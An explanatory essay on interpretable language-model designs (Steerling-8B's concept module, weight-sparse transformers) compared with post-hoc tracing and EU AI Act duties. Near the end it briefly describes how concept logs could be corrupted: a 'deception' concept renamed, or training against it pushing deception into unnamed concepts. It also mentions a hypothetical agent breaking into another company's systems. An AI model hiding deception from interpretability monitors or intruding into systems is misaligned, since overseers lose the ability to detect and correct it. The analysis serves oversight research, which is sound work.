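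A better measure is the fraction of the output that comes from concepts. For each predicted token, Madsen and colleagues add the absolute values of the contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder, then calculate the fraction that comes from the two kinds of concept. The average is 0.876. Because this includes unnamed concepts, the fraction from named concepts may be much smaller. The figure also rises when named and unnamed concepts cancel each other. If named concepts add 6 to a logit, unnamed concepts add 2 and the remainder adds 2, the fraction is 0.8. If they add 20, −12 and 2, the logit is still 10, but the fraction is 0.94.

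Removing the remainder would raise the fraction to 1 and make the module a strict bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, but it lowered capability enough that they kept the remainder. The 2020 trade-off between accuracy and a strict bottleneck therefore still applies to this language model.

With the remainder in place, the design seems to add fairly little to the model's size and to reduce its performance fairly little. The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Its lead over the two weakest, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, depends on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics where it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. On the other six benchmarks, both average about a point or more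 above it.

These models also differ in their data and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the module's performance penalty. Madsen and colleagues measured that penalty in much smaller models, trained with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute, and concluded that it doesn't grow with scale. Prediction error fell slightly faster in the models with the module, but those models started with a handicap, because the concept library makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model. The results are good evidence against a growing penalty, but the penalty at 8 billion parameters still has to be extrapolated.

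Steering was harder than the design suggests. After pretraining, Madsen and colleagues added the vectors of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the running vector in earlier layers, and a language model graded the resulting text. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting for them, but it damaged the writing so much that prompting did better overall. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered.

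Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to injected concepts by rewarding a high activation for the concept and a high probability for words associated with it. Both steering and the quality of the text improved. This training makes Steerling-8B easier to control, but it also makes steering weaker evidence about how the model produces ordinary outputs. A model that has learned to write about gardening when someone injects "gardening" may use other information when it writes about gardening without the injection.

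### Hidden information, side channels and wrong names

A unit trained to detect a concept can also carry other information. Suppose a bird classifier has a concept for black wings, and its detector gives 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for blackbirds. Both values mean "yes", but the second half of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Black wings would then appear in the explanation as the reason for a distinction that doesn't depend on wing colour. Researchers call this concept leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that it results from the usual training, which rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. To fix this, the paper adds a penalty for the other information.

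*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares two ways of training the halves, both from the original paper. In joint training, errors in the final answer also adjust the concept detectors, which can lead them to pass on extra information. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concept labels, so the final answer doesn't influence the detectors. But when the model is used, the second half has to work with the detectors' estimates, which it wasn't trained on.

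Steerling-8B was trained with both labelled concepts and the model's own estimates of them. Early in training, the module usually received the labels. Madsen and colleagues reduced their use to half the time during pretraining, and then to zero in a shorter training run that followed, because no labels exist when the model is in use. Whenever the module used the model's own estimates, training it to predict the text could push extra information into the named concepts.

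An investigator can test for leakage by taking inputs with identical true concepts and trying to predict something else from the estimates, such as the species of birds that all have black wings. If the predictions beat chance, the estimates contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. A quicker check is to round the estimates to 0 or 1 and see whether accuracy falls, although it may also fall because the second half of the network wasn't trained on rounded values.

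Information can also bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that if the second half also sees the raw input, nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation, because the input still reaches the answer through this side channel. Correcting "bone spurs" to zero has little effect if the network can still detect the spurs from the input. Some designs keep a side channel for accuracy and train it against an adversary trained to recover the concepts from it, which penalizes the channel for carrying them. The direct way to detect a bypass is to cut the channel and measure what the network can still do. In Steerling-8B, the remainder and the unnamed concepts are both channels of this kind. The model loses capability without the remainder, which shows that it relied on it.

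The names given to the parts may be wrong. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied post-hoc attribution to the detectors of concept bottleneck models and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. For example, a detector for wing colour may respond to the whole bird, because certain wing colours only occur in certain species. It would then misjudge the wing colour of an unusual bird, even though its estimates are correct on ordinary photographs.

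A person can find such errors by editing the input. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial benchmarks for these models, distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from changing the raw input so that the concept appears or disappears. Correcting the estimate for wing colour tests whether the answer depends on it, while repainting the wings in the image tests whether the detector measures wing colour at all, and a model could pass either test and fail the other.

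For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the words its vector promotes. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This tests a concept's effect on the output, but a concept can promote the right words and still become active on the wrong text.

A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, raises the broader objection that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the last step, where the concept vectors are part of the sum that determines the logits, but it is more plausible about the earlier layers. Those layers might first compute the word "Rome" and then activate whichever concepts usually accompany it. An investigator can't tell from the module whether this happened or the concepts led to "Rome", and would have to trace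 the earlier layers with post-hoc methods to find out.

### Networks with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code without naming anything in advance. Instead, they forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a computation over hundreds of others.

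To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A program then searched for the smallest circuit that still performed each task well when every unit outside it was held at its average activation. At equal prediction error on the training text, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary, dense model. Removing these circuits from the full network severely damaged performance, so they were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

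The factor of 16 depends partly on how connections are counted. The program removes whole units rather than single connections, and every nonzero weight between the remaining units counts as a connection. In a dense model nearly all of those weights are nonzero, including many that may hardly matter. A search that removed individual connections might give a smaller factor.

The circuits themselves are easier to judge. The one for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections:

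1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, and its sign determines which mark the model writes.

The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that somebody could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task.

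Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This explanation predicts mistakes on long lists, because the average falls as the text grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which could fall below the threshold. The complete sparse model did fail on long nested lists in this way, and dense models of similar ability made the same error. Predicting an unexpected failure is much stronger evidence for the explanation than reproducing the behaviour that the circuit came from.

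Gao and colleagues took about a researcher-day to understand each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they chose those three because the circuits looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. The researchers tested circuits by holding all other units at their average values, which is an easier test than replacing those values with ones from other texts. In early experiments, the circuits often failed the harder test.

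The main obstacle is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the units that handle such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but expect that these models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to keep the models' circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

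### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether one description could cover all of a weight's effects. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising those places, such as "a letter after an opening quotation mark".

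Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked a rule by removing the weight, then restoring it only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.001, which undoes 90% of the increase. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the error to 2.008, which undoes 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. They count a weight as interpretable if it scores at least 0.75 with a rule that covers no more than half of the text.

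The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column requires a reliably high average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text that produced the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
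| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. By the strictest measure, sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable description from 1.5% to 9.6%, which is a large improvement but still leaves over 90% without one. Weights with a large effect did better, and about a quarter of them passed in the sparse models.

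Like other tests that remove one part at a time, this one misses redundancy, so no rule could describe when the weight inside A matters in the five-component network. Also, a rule that passes the test describes where a weight matters but not what it contributes there.

### Should the model be readable from the start?

The best-known argument for building readable models is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to the model. She also says that a model need not be opaque to be accurate. For example, a few rules about age and past offences predicted whether defendants would be rearrested about as well as a widely used commercial system.

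This argument is strong for that kind of problem, with a few meaningful inputs and a yes-or-no answer. The early concept bottleneck results extend it to some images. But nobody has a short list of rules that can write a legal summary or fix a bug. For language models, the strictest readable designs have real drawbacks. Steerling lost ability without its remainder, and weight-sparse training takes a hundred times as much compute. A hospital sorting X-rays could reasonably follow Rudin's advice even though a company building a general chatbot can't yet.

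Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary training rewards language models only for correct predictions, so it doesn't push them to develop parts that a person can name or remove cleanly. They ask for five properties: the units take part in the computation, their scores predict the effects of interventions, the interventions resemble conditions from training, the names are accurate, and the units account for most of the prediction.

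Their model does have an advantage on the third. It was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word of the prompt produces the kind of input it was trained on, whereas zeroing an activation in an ordinary network may not. However, they score the words with integrated gradients, which also runs the model on blends of the mask and the actual word. Training included many masks and actual words, but no blends of the two.

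However, Madsen and colleagues are too dismissive of post-hoc tracing. They say that sparse autoencoder features fail to predict the effects of interventions, but researchers can test each feature, and some do predict them. For example, swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that such features exist for the output under investigation. Readable designs need testing too, since Steerling-8B initially failed to respond to many of its own concepts.

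They also argue that two equally accurate networks may work differently inside, so a post-hoc explanation depends on which network training happened to produce. In their approach, every network uses the same list of concepts. That makes explanations easier to compare, but explanations of two networks could still attribute the same answer to different concepts.

The strongest practical argument for post-hoc methods is that the models people need to investigate already exist. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, building a more readable successor doesn't explain what happened. Some readability can still be carried over to existing models. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts projections onto named concepts into an existing language model, and in its evaluation the altered model maintained its performance and its agreement with the original. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model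 alongside a dense one, with learned translations called bridges between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example, involving colons, had a weaker effect. Both examples used a four-layer model.

| | Concept module | Weight-sparse network | Post-hoc tracing |
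|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the model | About 4% of parameters at 8 billion; more if the bottleneck is strict | 100 to 1,000 times the compute at equal ability | None |
| Cost per investigation | One run to read the scores, more to test them | About a researcher-day for a simple circuit | From one backward pass to a run per component, plus interpretation |
| Coverage | The last step only, with unnamed concepts and a remainder | The whole route, for simple tasks in small models | Any part of the network, often with large gaps |
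| Models already in use | Only after modification | Only through bridges, so far in tiny models | Yes |

Resistance to tampering is hard to put in the table because it depends on who might tamper. A digital signature can show that nobody altered a log of concepts after the run, but not that the concepts were named accurately. If a developer renamed a concept from "deception" to "politeness", every output and score would stay the same. An outsider could discover this only by checking which texts activate the concept and which words it promotes, which requires access to the model.

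Training can also corrupt the record unintentionally. If a developer penalises a model whenever the "deception" concept is active, the model might become more honest, or the same information might move into an unnamed concept. The forum post calls optimising a model against the signals people use to check it "The Most Forbidden Technique". Post-hoc tools are safer only while nobody trains against them, and they give a dishonest investigator more freedom to choose a convenient baseline. Routed modules are somewhat more reliable here because, whatever an expert is named, it can't have computed anything at a token where it didn't run.

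### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on both logging and explanation, but neither requires tracing an output to the components that produced it. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but need not include activations, expert numbers or concept scores. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

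Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision made with the help of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The deployer, such as a bank or an employer, has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Many deployers buy access to a model and never see its weights, so they couldn't meet a duty to name the responsible neurons. Article 13 is more relevant here because it requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. It doesn't prescribe a method, so either a concept bottleneck or a well-tested post-hoc tool could help a provider comply.

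The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a separate chapter with an original start date of 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether the delay covers this article, since the right it grants depends on a system counting as high-risk.
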